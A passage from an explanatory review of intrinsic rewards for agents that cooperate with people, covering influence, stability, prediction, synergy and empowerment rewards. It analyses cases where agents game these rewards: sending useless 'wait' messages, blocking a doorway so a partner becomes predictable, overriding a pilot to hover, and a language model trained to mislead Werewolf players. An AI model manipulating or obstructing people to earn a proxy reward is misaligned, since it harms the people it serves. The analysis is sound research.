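Jaques and colleagues argue that rewarding influence through messages avoids the problem. In their second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every timestep, which the others received at the next one. One policy chose the symbols and another chose the movements, and only the symbol policy earned influence reward. The researchers expect this influence to be helpful because listeners can ignore symbols and, since only task reward shapes their movements, will learn to react only to symbols that help them earn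 more of it.

Some of their results fit this. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol policy no task reward, and the group still outscored plain agents by 166 to 89. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of timesteps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, the agents that others influenced more also earned more task reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are weaker evidence because some combinations train better than others, so agents in a successful run could both respond more to symbols and collect more apples without one causing the other.

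The argument depends on the listener continuing to learn. Suppose the agent in the kitchen can't block the doorway but can send one of three messages: "I'm getting the plate", "I'm getting the onions" or "wait". If the human model responds with the same probabilities as in the doorway table, the influence rewards are also the same, and an agent that chooses its messages for influence alone tells the human to wait in 48% of rounds. A partner that was learning from task reward would discover that waiting never earns any and start ignoring the message, so the agent would stop earning influence reward for it. A cloned human model doesn't learn, so training with one removes this safeguard. The model keeps obeying "wait", and the agent keeps being rewarded for sending it.

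A real person learns, and may stop listening after only a few useless messages. But by then the agent has finished training, and the person has lost those rounds. Jaques and colleagues limit their claim to repeated play, where an agent that sends unreliable messages loses its influence over time, and say that this may not hold in one-off encounters. Many people interact with an assistant or a robot only briefly, and may be unable to check whether its advice helped. In those conditions, a reward for changing what people do could also reward manipulating them.

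Influence through language can work against the listener. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes training language models to sway votes in One Night Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the Werewolf. The model plays the Werewolf's ally, the Minion, and tries to steer the vote towards an innocent player. The other players lose if they believe it. They are free to ignore it, and it earns reward only if they change their votes.

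One remedy is to reward only influence in the right direction. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had small language models jointly choose one of four options, each rated on five attributes. Each model saw only some of the ratings. After each message, a program calculated the probability each listener should now give the best option, and rewarded the speaker for the increase. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, the speaker earns one bit for each, or two in total.

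Even this wasn't enough on its own, because a speaker could invent a rating that happened to point to the best option. Chen and colleagues therefore reward only statements that are true and supported by the speaker's evidence, and they penalise fabricated ones. They don't penalise a true, supported rating that temporarily makes the best option look worse.

They then tested the models on seven other collaboration tasks, each scored out of 100. Their method raised the largest model's combined score from 353 to 384, while otherwise identical training that rewarded only the team's final answer raised it to 364. The two smaller models gained 25 and 28 points, compared with 2 and 3 under the final-answer reward. The listeners were copies of the same model, so the results don't show how people would respond. The method also requires the right answer during training. Chen and colleagues note that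 open-ended tasks would require some other way to value information.

### Rewarding a steady partner

In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) use a stability reward to encourage an agent to behave in ways that keep its partner's strategy the same, because learning a best response to one fixed strategy is much easier than keeping up with a changing one. They give the example of two volleyball players and a ball that falls between them. If both hesitate every time, neither learns what to expect, but if one always steps back, the other learns to take the ball.

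In their setting, the two players meet repeatedly, and the partner may change strategy between meetings depending on what happened in the last one. The agent never observes the strategy directly. Instead, an encoder reads the record of the previous meeting and produces a code for the strategy it expects next. A second network has to predict the next meeting's events and task rewards using that code, and this trains the encoder to capture whatever matters about the partner. The total reward is

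(1 − β) × task reward − β × distance between the last two strategy codes.

In most of their experiments, the codes were categories, and the distance was 0 if the category stayed the same and 1 if it changed. They set β to 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested a reward for keeping the partner's strategy stable in seven simulated tasks. In one, a fast car has to overtake a slower one. If the fast car moves into the left lane early, the other driver moves right at their next meeting. Otherwise, the other driver merges into whichever lane the fast car last used. The agent with the stability reward learned to pass early on the left, and was the only one that learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, the agent had to find a goal using messages from a partner who kept changing their meaning unless the agent came close. The agent with the stability reward did better than even an agent that could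 see the partner's true strategy.

In each task, the researchers programmed the partner to follow an exact rule that let the agent steady it. In most of the tasks, every partner strategy was equally good, so settling on one didn't reduce task reward. More generally, they note that steadying the partner shouldn't reduce task reward in the long run if at least one stable strategy is as good as any other.

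The doorway example shows why this condition matters. A human who always finds the doorway blocked settles into waiting, which is a steady strategy. An agent that always blocks therefore earns the maximum stability reward, though it earns no influence reward. An agent that always fetches the plate, with a human who has settled on onions, earns the same stability reward and also scores, so the choice between the two agents depends on the task reward. If people were steadiest when the agent got in their way, the stability and task rewards would conflict.

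Wang and colleagues left the question of how to stabilise human behaviour for later work, because people adapt over repeated interactions in much more complicated ways than the programmed partners they used.

In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) then tried the stability method with people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot earned reward when the blocks ended up in a particular order, which the person didn't know. Eighteen participants each built 35 towers with one of two robots, after instructions to stack from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The robot with the stability method often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so people stacked them roughly at random and its reward fluctuated. The robot with the new method spaced the blocks out and steered people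 towards the target tower, and it scored significantly higher over the last five towers.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the stability reward, because the two robots differed in other ways. The new one inferred the person's habits from several past meetings instead of one, and it kept updating its partner model for each new person. In a follow-up, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) blame the older method's assumption that everyone reacts to the robot in the same way.

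They left the stability method out of their own studies with people because it did worse in pilot tests with simulated humans than an earlier version without the stability reward, and because their tasks needed partners who kept changing their behaviour. In a game of tag, for example, people choose a new hiding place each round.

### Rewarding distinct responses to different partners

The influence reward is given to an agent when its partner's behaviour depends on its own. An agent can also be rewarded when its own behaviour varies with its partner. *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023) does this with a two-level agent. A manager observes the game and picks one of four to six numbered skills, and a low-level policy chooses the actions for that skill. Ideally, each skill would suit a different kind of partner, but the low-level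 policy can end up acting the same way whichever skill the manager picks.

To keep the skills apart, they reuse the influence formula within a single agent. The manager's choice of skill takes the place of the agent's action, and the agent's own action takes the place of the partner's:

intrinsic reward = KL(action probabilities with the chosen skill ‖ action probabilities averaged over all skills).

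The average weights each skill by the probability that the manager would choose it.

Loo and colleagues give this reward to the manager. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) instead gives it to the low-level policy, in a method called intrinsic action disentanglement. The paper argues that the 2023 agent's skills could still collapse because its low-level policy learned only from task reward. In the newer method, the manager learns only from task reward, and the agent learns when to switch skills, whereas the 2023 agent switched at random intervals.

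Neither version of the formula includes a term for the partner. Suppose one skill in the two-job kitchen fetches the plate 90% of the time and the other fetches onions 90% of the time. If the manager is equally likely to choose either, each skill earns an intrinsic reward of about 0.37 nats. With a partner who always fetches onions, the agent would score 0.9 a round using the plate skill but only 0.1 using the onion skill. The intrinsic reward is the same in both cases, so the agent has to learn from task reward which skill suits which partner.

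The reward also shrinks as the manager recognises its partner. Once the manager assigns the right skill a probability of 90%, that skill earns only about 0.03 nats. In the 2023 version the manager receives this reward, so it loses reward as it becomes more certain which skill to choose. Moving the reward to the low-level policy removes that conflict.

The 2023 study has the clearer test, because Loo and colleagues also trained their agent without the intrinsic reward and changed nothing else. They compared both versions with an ordinary one-level agent that had practised with the same varied partners. These are the average scores with a cloned human model that none of the agents had practised with:

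| Layout | One-level agent | Two levels, no intrinsic reward | Two levels, with intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 155 | 157 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 262 | 238 | 267 |
| Coordination Ring | 121 | 130 | 149 |
| Forced Coordination | 44 | 36 | 51 |
| Counter Circuit | 39 | 21 | 48 |

With the intrinsic reward, the two-level agent did best on all five layouts, but without it, it did worse than the simpler agent on three. The differences in Cramped Room are small enough to be chance, but the gains elsewhere are larger. A test with simulated partners gave similar results except in Forced Coordination. In games with 72 people, the full agent averaged 19 points more than the one-level agent and 64 more than an agent trained with a model that imitates human play. Loo and colleagues didn't have people play with the version without the intrinsic reward, so the reward's contribution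 to these scores is unknown.

The 2026 paper compares its agent with a retrained version of the 2023 one. Twenty-four people completed sessions with both:

| Layout | 2023 method, cloned human | 2026 method, cloned human | 2023 method, people | 2026 method, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
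| Forced Coordination | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |

The newer agent scored higher everywhere. The paper reports an improvement of 22% to 47% with people, although the averages in its table work out at 30% to 75%. In demonstration games in Cramped Room, different skills became active when the human took different routes, as the method was designed to do.

However, the retrained 2023 agent is much weaker than the original. Loo and colleagues trained theirs for a billion timesteps, while every agent in the 2026 comparison had 10 million. When paired with a cloned human model, the original 2023 agent scores higher than the 2026 agent on all five layouts, and more than twice as high in Asymmetric Advantages. The two studies fitted their cloned models separately, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the new method may mainly help agents learn faster. The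 2026 paper also doesn't test its agent without the intrinsic reward, so the improvement could come partly from learning when to switch skills.

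## Rewards for predicting the partner and for being predictable

Two people cooking together coordinate better when each can predict what the other will do next. A designer can reward an agent for predicting its partner correctly, or for doing what its partner expects. An agent can do either without the other. An agent that always fetches onions is easy to predict even if it ignores its partner, and an agent that predicts its partner perfectly may still be unpredictable itself.

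### Rewarding correct guesses about beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for predicting what other agents believe. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want. They give each agent's network a layer that outputs its beliefs about chosen facts, such as whether a door is locked, and they train this layer on the true answers. Each agent also predicts the other agents' beliefs. If the door is locked but agent A's belief layer outputs "unlocked", the correct prediction of A's belief by agent B is "unlocked".

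The error in these guesses is subtracted from the reward:

prediction reward = −(1/*K*) × Σᵢ error(guess about agent *i*, agent *i*'s belief)

Here *K* is the number of agents. The program multiplies this reward by a weight λ and adds it to the task reward. The error is mean squared error for numerical beliefs and cross-entropy for beliefs with a few possible values.

The test was a deception task with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents earn more when one of them is close to the target and an adversary is far from it. The good agents receive a signal about their distance to the target, while the adversary has to infer which landmark is the target by watching them. All the agents in the last three rows of the table have the belief layer. The scores are averages over five training runs, and a less negative score is better for the adversary.

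| Who earns the prediction reward | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no agent has a belief layer | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Nobody | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side earned the prediction reward did better. With it, the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, and the adversary moved to a landmark more decisively. So the reward can help an agent work against others as well as with them.

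Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. The added reward raised the good agents' score by 0.55, but the reported variation in their score was 0.44, and the scores come from the best training settings found for each version. The study also didn't include a version trained to make the same predictions without being rewarded for them. Jaques and colleagues found that learning to predict others helps even without a reward, so some of the gain may come from the predictions alone.

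During training, the program reads the other agents' beliefs directly from their networks. The trained agent doesn't need this access, so it could in principle play with people. But a cloned human model has no belief layer and outputs only probabilities for the next action. A designer using one for training would have to reward the agent for predicting actions, or collect separate data on what people believe as they play.

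### The difference between a prediction loss and a prediction reward

Training can use a prediction error as a loss, which adjusts the predictor to improve its next guess, or as a reward, which also changes the actions the agent takes.

Suppose that in some situation the partner's true action probabilities are *p* and the predictor's are *q*. The average cross-entropy error is

error = entropy of *p* + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

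The entropy measures how uncertain the partner's action is even to a perfect predictor. The KL divergence measures the additional loss from the predictor's mistakes. Training the predictor can reduce only the KL divergence, because the situations it learns from have already happened. An agent rewarded for low prediction error can also reduce the entropy by choosing situations in which its partner is easy to predict.

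Oguntola and colleagues chose their reward because they want agents to seek out situations where others' present and future beliefs are predictable, for example by observing or communicating with them. In the kitchen, such an agent might look over to see what the human is carrying.

However, the agent could also make the human predictable by getting in the way. Take the human model from the doorway example, which mostly waits when blocked. When the agent fetches the plate, the human's response has an entropy of

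−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

and the figure is the same when it fetches onions. When the agent blocks the doorway, the entropy is

−(2 × 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.9 ln 0.9) ≈ 0.39 nats.

With a perfect predictor, the agent therefore earns −0.39 a round for blocking and −0.90 for doing something useful. If this is its only reward, it should block in every round. Always blocking reduces the influence reward to zero but keeps the prediction reward at its highest value. With the task reward added, fetching earns 0.6 − 0.90λ and blocking earns −0.39λ, so blocking earns more once λ exceeds about 1.2.

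When the training partner is a model of human behaviour, the program has access to *p* and can remove the entropy from the reward, leaving only the KL term. An agent that predicted perfectly would then get zero reward in every situation and have no incentive to block. But an agent that predicted imperfectly would still get more reward by avoiding the situations it predicts badly, which are the ones it most needs to practise.

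A prediction loss avoids these incentives, but in one small exploratory comparison, learning to predict a familiar partner went with doing worse with others. Ruhdorfer (2023), in *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, trained Overcooked agents with up to three losses, for predicting the partner's next action, its next goal (such as picking up a tomato) and its network's internal state. In self-play on Asymmetric Advantages, an agent with all three losses scored 308 with its training partner, compared with 188 for an agent with none. With agents from other training runs, the agent with all three averaged 177 and the agent with none averaged 204.

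Ruhdorfer then trained agents with varied partners and tested them with a planning program that imitates human play. On Asymmetric Advantages, the losses raised the score of one kind of agent from 258 to between 271 and 274. Agents trained with Yu and colleagues' hidden-preference partners scored 277 without the losses and between 270 and 274 with them. The losses seem to have helped most with agents that still had room to improve after training with partners, and they didn't raise scores above that of the best existing agent.

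### Staying near a partner the agent predicts badly

An agent that sees only part of the scene may have little chance to learn about its partner. In *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023) warn that an agent trained to predict its surroundings may go where there are no other agents, because an empty, unchanging scene is easy to predict. In their experiments, giving agents a model of others did not by itself make them meet others more often.

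They reward the agent for each recent timestep in which it could see another agent. This reward is larger when the agent predicts others' actions poorly or when its task reward has fallen. This reverses the incentive in the doorway example, because poor predictions now lead the agent to move closer to its partner.

They tested it in a game where two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour. Neither can see its own colour, so each relies on a message from the other. The team's score is the negative of the average distance to the goals, which makes scores closer to zero better. These are results for 50-step games:

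| Agent | Team score | Error in predicting the partner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| No partner model | −17.72 | – |
| No partner model, reward for meeting | −17.66 | – |
| Partner model | −17.39 | 1.22 |
| Partner model, influence reward | −17.18 | 1.12 |
| Partner model, reward for meeting (fixed weight) | −16.82 | 0.84 |
| Partner model, reward for meeting (adaptive weight) | −16.64 | 0.86 |

The second row shows that without a partner model, the reward for meeting made almost no difference. With a partner model, the reward helped because the agent learned to predict its partner and sent messages that the partner could interpret, not because the agent was near its partner. The gain is small, at about 4% of the total distance.

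The partners in this game were fixed programs that lost nothing by having another agent close by, but closeness could be a problem for a person carrying hot soup through a narrow kitchen. To avoid this, a designer could restrict the reward to an early phase of training, or reward the agent for having a clear view of the person instead of for being close.

### Rewarding an agent for doing what others expect

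*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "expectation alignment", rewards an agent for being predictable to its neighbours. Suppose several agents have to cover several goals, and each agent can see only part of the map. If one agent reliably goes to the nearest goal, its neighbours can leave that goal to it and look for others.

Each agent trains a model that takes its current observation and action and predicts its next observation. Ideally, the reward would use the neighbours' models:

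alignment reward = −(1/*N*) × Σⱼ ‖agent's next observation − neighbour *j*'s prediction of it‖

The sum covers the *N* agents within view, including the agent itself. An agent that trains separately has no access to its neighbours' models, so it estimates each neighbour's prediction by running its own model on only the part of the scene that both agents can see.

The formula doesn't quite match the idea behind it, because the model receives the agent's action as an input and so doesn't have to predict it. The model can only be wrong about what happens next, for example when another agent moves unexpectedly. The reward therefore favours actions with predictable results, even though a neighbour may not have expected the actions themselves. An agent that stands still in a quiet corner would also score well, so the task reward has to make it move.

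Ma and colleagues compared this reward with curiosity rewards, which use the same prediction error with the opposite sign. The "own view" versions leave the neighbours out. In the tasks with mixed agents, half of the agents are large and slow, and the other half are small and fast.

| Added reward | 3 identical agents | 5 identical agents | 4 mixed agents | 6 mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 460 | 284 | 617 |
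| Curiosity, own view | 134 | 458 | 286 | 703 |
| Curiosity, neighbours' view | 125 | 497 | 262 | 695 |
| Predictability, own view | 156 | 498 | 292 | 647 |
| Predictability, neighbours' view | 141 | 489 | 312 | 639 |

Some form of predictability reward did best in three of the four tasks. But with three identical agents, the version that takes neighbours into account scored only 2 points more than no added reward, well within the margin of error. With five agents, the better curiosity reward did as well as the predictability reward.

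There is better evidence that the reward affects how agents divide the work. When the researchers started all the agents at equal distances from all the goals, agents without the reward headed for the same goal, while agents with it spread out. Agents with the reward also did better on average when paired with agents from other training runs.

Against adversaries, Ma and colleagues reverse the sign of the reward, so an agent earns more when its opponents' predictions would be wrong. In a game where two agents keep two opponents away from a goal, this raised the average score from 4.6 to 19.5. In a deception task similar to Oguntola and colleagues', it made no difference (92, compared with 94 without an added reward), while rewarding agents for being predictable to teammates raised the score to 102.

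### When the neighbour is a person

The stand-in relies on the assumption that a neighbour who sees the same scene would make the same prediction, which is reasonable for agents with the same body and training. The stand-in worked less well with six mixed agents, where curiosity did better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reward becomes misleading in this case because agents of different sizes and speeds are harder to predict. Task scores also tended to fall when they added noise to the model's predictions.

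A person differs from the agent far more than a slow agent differs from a fast one. After millions of practice steps, the agent's model may perfectly predict the agent's own odd habits, which a new human partner has never seen. The agent would then earn a high reward for behaviour that surprises its partner, and the training scores would not show the problem.

A human model fitted by behaviour cloning doesn't solve this, because it predicts what people do, not what they expect the agent to do. To learn about expectations, a developer could pause recorded games and ask players what they think the other cook will do next. It would be easier to assume that people expect others to act as they would themselves. The program would then put the cloned model in the agent's position and reward the agent with the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the agent's action.

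This reward can conflict with dividing the work. Suppose both players in the two-job kitchen start near the onions, where people fetch onions 90% of the time. The agent earns ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for fetching onions and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for fetching the plate. But the human is also likely to fetch onions, so the team averages 0.1 if the agent fetches onions and 0.9 if it fetches the plate. If the added reward has a weight above about 0.36, the agent fetches onions anyway.

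Even an accurate model of expectations might not make the agent easy to work with. Ma and colleagues point out that a predictable agent isn't necessarily legible, which means that its actions show early on what it is trying to do. If the onions and plates are side by side at the far end of the kitchen, an agent that walks straight down the middle takes the expected route, but the person can't tell which item it is going for until the last step. If the agent veers towards the plates from the start, its path is slightly unusual, but the person knows at once to get the onions.

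### Surprise as a reason to interact

People are harder to predict than most objects, so a curiosity reward might draw an agent towards them. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tested this in a simulation of the perceptual crossing experiment, which psychologists have used to study how people recognise one another through minimal contact.

Two agents move left and right along a circular track. An agent receives the same signal when it crosses the other agent, a stationary object or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a fixed distance. Only a direct meeting sends a signal to both agents. Human pairs in the original experiment spent most of their time interacting with each other, although the signals were identical.

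The curiosity reward was largest when an agent's predictor made a confident but wrong prediction about the next signal. Agents with this reward showed no overall preference for each other. Fernando and colleagues explain that any predictor has limits, so an agent can keep finding surprises by moving back and forth across an ordinary object.

Agents did cross each other far more often than they crossed objects or shadows under two rewards that required a response from the other agent. The first was for imitating and being imitated. The second was for mutual information in both directions: between an agent's actions and the signals it received afterwards, and between the signals it received and its own later actions. Removing the reward for responding to the other agent made little difference.

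That part mattered in a second task, in which one agent earned task reward when its partner was in the correct half of the track. The partner earned nothing for being there and wasn't told which half was correct. With the two-way reward, the informed agent learned to guide its partner. With no intrinsic reward, the partner didn't cooperate. The pair did worse with only the reward for influencing than with both parts. In all these simulations, both agents had the reward and learned together. A person won't have been trained with this reward, and Fernando and colleagues don't expect the policies to work with other partners.

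Curiosity can still help in games where an agent can't avoid its partner. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran ran a test in the card game Hanabi (in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They combined the task reward with a reward for unfamiliar situations and a third reward that the program learned during training. The combination beat task reward alone (*p* = 0.013). The learned reward had only 1% of the total weight, so most of the gain probably came from exploration. Neither added reward used a model of the partner. Researchers often use Hanabi to test how well agents reason about other players, but this result means that a higher score isn't enough to show that an agent's reasoning about them has improved.

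### Using predictions without rewarding them

A prediction reward treats every improvement in accuracy as equally valuable. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) shows that the value of accuracy depends on how the agent uses the prediction. Suppose that, compared with playing safe, acting on a correct prediction gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses *c* points. Acting on predictions then scores higher on average than playing safe only if their accuracy is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 75% when *c* is 3.

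In an experiment with four-player Hanabi, each player had a hidden convention for reading hints. A colour hint meant "play this card" to one player and "keep it" to another. Teams that gave only hints that were safe under both conventions scored 11 to 13 points, and teams that knew every convention scored 18 to 20. With five lives, guessing a teammate's convention was worthwhile only when the guesses were more than 62% accurate. With one life, where a single bad play ends the game, the threshold was 85%.

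In another task, a program had to guess which jobs twelve workers were suited to. Its guesses were right only 42% to 53% of the time, so acting on them would have been worse than doing nothing if the errors had been random. But acting on them beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 cases, because the program hardly ever made the more harmful kind of mistake. Rewarding an agent only for accuracy could therefore lead it to improve predictions that don't affect any decision while neglecting a rare mistake that ruins the game.

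The alternative is to train the predictor with a loss, let the agent use its output, and reward the agent only for the task. The agent then gains nothing from blocking a doorway to make its partner predictable, unless blocking also raises the task score. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach with a planner. Its agents infer what others believe from how they act and use those inferred beliefs in planning, which reduced collisions and duplicated work.

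Ni and colleagues' Overcooked agent, which switches between specialist policies, shows how this can work with learned policies. One network learns to predict the intentions of all the practice partners, and each cluster of similar partners has its own network that learns to predict theirs. During a game, the agent adds up the KL divergence between each cluster network's predictions and the general network's, then uses the specialist for the cluster with the lowest total. It starts each game with a random specialist because it has no evidence yet.

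When paired with new simulated partners, this agent matched or beat a single policy trained with all the same practice partners on six of seven layouts, and on all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Choosing specialists without the predictions lowered the score. In Counter Circuit, where Ni and colleagues tried between 5 and 75 practice partners, the agent's advantage grew with the number of partners.

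The choice of what to predict made less difference. The full version distinguishes 44 intentions, such as taking an onion from a particular pile. Versions with 11 or 6 broader intentions scored slightly lower, as did one that predicted only the six basic actions. Ni and colleagues warn that too little detail in the list can make two different strategies look the same, so the program may choose the wrong specialist.

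## Rewards for complementing the partner

Two rewards come closer to measuring whether an agent adds something its partner lacks than rewards for influencing the partner or being predictable do. One is for results that the players can produce only by acting at the same time. The other is for widening the range of things that the partner can bring about.

### Effects that neither player could cause alone

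To open a water bottle, you hold the base with one hand while twisting the cap with the other. If you let go of the base before twisting, the whole bottle spins. In *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020) base a reward for a pair of robot arms on this difference between acting together and taking turns.

They first train two networks. One, *f*_A, predicts what happens to the object when arm A acts alone, and *f*_B does the same for arm B. Feeding the output of the first network into the second predicts what would happen if the arms took turns:

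turn-taking prediction = *f*_B(*f*_A(object, A's action), B's action)

synergy reward = ‖actual result − turn-taking prediction‖

The double vertical lines stand for the distance between the two results. Suppose a heavy bar takes both arms to lift, so the turn-taking prediction is that it stays on the table. If the arms lift together and raise it 25 cm, the reward is 25. If only one arm lifts, the bar stays on the table as predicted and the reward is zero.

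A second version of the reward replaces the actual result with the output of a third network, trained on both arms acting together. Every part of the formula is then a neural network, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and adjust the policy to increase it.

Chitnis and colleagues tested both versions in six simulated tasks. In four of them, two arms had to twist a bottle cap, lift a slippery ball, turn a corkscrew or lift a heavy bar. In the fifth, two walking robots pushed a block, and in the sixth, two players moved a football that each had to control at some point. The task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and it had ten times the weight of the synergy reward.

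Adding the synergy reward let the agents learn a task with up to five times fewer samples than the task reward alone. This comparison counts only steps taken with the task reward available, so it excludes the 100,000 samples of random solo practice used to train each of the two single-arm networks. Adding an ordinary curiosity reward instead slowed learning, because the agents looked for anything their predictor got wrong. With the synergy reward alone, the arms still acted together, but not in ways that solved the task.

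One policy controlled both arms in these experiments. To replace arm B with a person, a designer would need to fit *f*_B to recordings of people handling the objects alone, and would need a human model to choose the person's actions during training. The reward would also count errors in *f*_B as joint effects. If the people in the solo recordings were too weak to lift a box, the agent would earn synergy reward for merely touching it while a stronger person lifted it.

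The reward also leaves out most of the help that matters in a kitchen. When the human fetches onions and the agent fetches a plate, the synergy reward is zero because taking turns would give the same result. It is also zero when one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. Chitnis and colleagues suggest extending the idea from single actions to sequences of actions, which might cover some of these cases. In its current form, the reward suits jobs like carrying a table together, but it doesn't distinguish good joint effects from bad ones, so two people would also earn it for tearing a tablecloth by pulling at both ends.

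### Measuring what a person can bring about

When the designer doesn't know what a person wants, an added reward can encourage the agent to keep many different outcomes within the person's reach. Empowerment measures this range of outcomes. Used this way, it captures the person's effect on the world, unlike the influence reward, which measures the agent's effect on its partner.

Suppose a person in a kitchen is equally likely to choose to go into the hall or to stay. If the door to the hall is open, their choice determines where they will be, so the choice and the later location share 1 bit of mutual information. If the agent is blocking the door, the person stays in the kitchen whatever they choose, so the mutual information is 0.

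There are two ways to turn this into a definition:

- empowerment = the largest mutual information between the person's actions and the later state, over all the ways the person could choose their actions;
- effective empowerment = the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, given how the person and the agent in fact behave.

Empowerment and effective empowerment differ when people have habits. If the person goes through the open door 90% of the time, empowerment is still 1 bit, because they could have gone through half the time, but effective empowerment falls to 0.47 bits. If they always go through, effective empowerment is zero whether the door is open or not, so an agent rewarded for it gains nothing by keeping open the one door that the person uses. The agent does gain from keeping the door open if it meets many people, half of whom want to leave and half of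 whom want to stay.

In the earlier doorway example, blocking the human earned the most influence reward and the most prediction reward. Effective empowerment reverses this ranking. A blocked human achieves the same thing whatever they try, so blocking earns no reward. If the agent instead fetches something and each of the human's choices leads to a different result, the agent earns the full entropy of that choice, about 0.90 nats.

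But the agent earns 0.90 nats whether it fetches the plate or onions. In the two-job kitchen, when the human fetches onions 70% of the time, both jobs again earn the agent the same reward, 0.88 bits. Empowerment gives the agent a reason to stay out of the way, but here it doesn't indicate which job the human will leave undone.

### Estimating empowerment with random moves

Computing empowerment exactly requires searching over every way of choosing a sequence of actions, which is slow in all but small worlds. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", uses a rough substitute. From the current state, the program simulates several sequences of random actions and records where each one ends. It then adds the variance of the end points, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary reward.

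This is quick enough to run while a person plays, but variance isn't the same as control. Two possible end points ten metres apart have 100 times the variance of two end points one metre apart, although a choice between two places carries 1 bit of information in both cases. Random gusts of wind would also spread the end points without giving the person any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

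They first tested the idea in a gridworld, a small board of squares, where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The agent could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. They compared it with an agent that used goal inference, which keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The average number of steps excludes games in which the person never reached the goal.

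| Agent's method | Person in a corner: success | Steps | Person in the centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the true one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true one missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counting distinct outcomes | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
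| Empowerment, variance substitute | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise the agent sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. An empowerment reward would end this deadlock, because moving the block away gives the person more options. But an agent with this reward is slower, because it also clears paths that the person doesn't need.

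Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learning copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Each person played 50 games with a copilot whose reward included the variance term and 50 with one whose reward didn't. They landed 33% of the time with the variance term and 17% without it (*p* < 0.0001). The copilot trained with the term had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. People also rated this copilot higher for making parts of the task easier. They also reported somewhat more control with it, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

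When the empowerment term had a larger weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go anywhere, unlike a landed one, so in this game the reward for keeping options open works against the player's goal of landing.

### Learning the estimate from experience

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replace the random simulations with neural networks. They introduce the term effective empowerment and estimate this quantity from records of a person and an agent acting together.

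The method is contrastive, meaning the networks learn by telling real pairs from mismatched ones. The program takes a batch of moments from past play, each paired with a later state, and shuffles the later states. The networks are trained to match each moment with its own later state. One network receives the situation and both players' actions, a second receives the same information without the human's action, and a third represents the later state.

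If the human's action makes the matching easier, that action must have affected what came later. The difference between the first two networks' scores gives the reward, which, apart from a constant, estimates

log [probability of the later state given the human's action / probability of the later state without knowing it].

In the door example, suppose the person leaves and is later in the hall. The probability of finding them there is 1 if their action is known and 0.5 if it isn't, so the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the door blocked, the probability of finding them in the kitchen is 1 in both cases, so the reward is zero. The average of this reward over many moments is the effective empowerment. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can also be rewarded for setting up situations where the person will have more control later.

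In the gridworld with two blocks, this agent eventually did about as well as one using the variance substitute, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than the variance agent, which did worse than one moving at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the agents in Overcooked with a behaviour-cloned human as partner. The "reward inference" agent tries to recover the partner's reward from its behaviour.

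| Layout | Contrastive estimate | Reward inference | Variance substitute | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72 | 60 | 37 | 59 |
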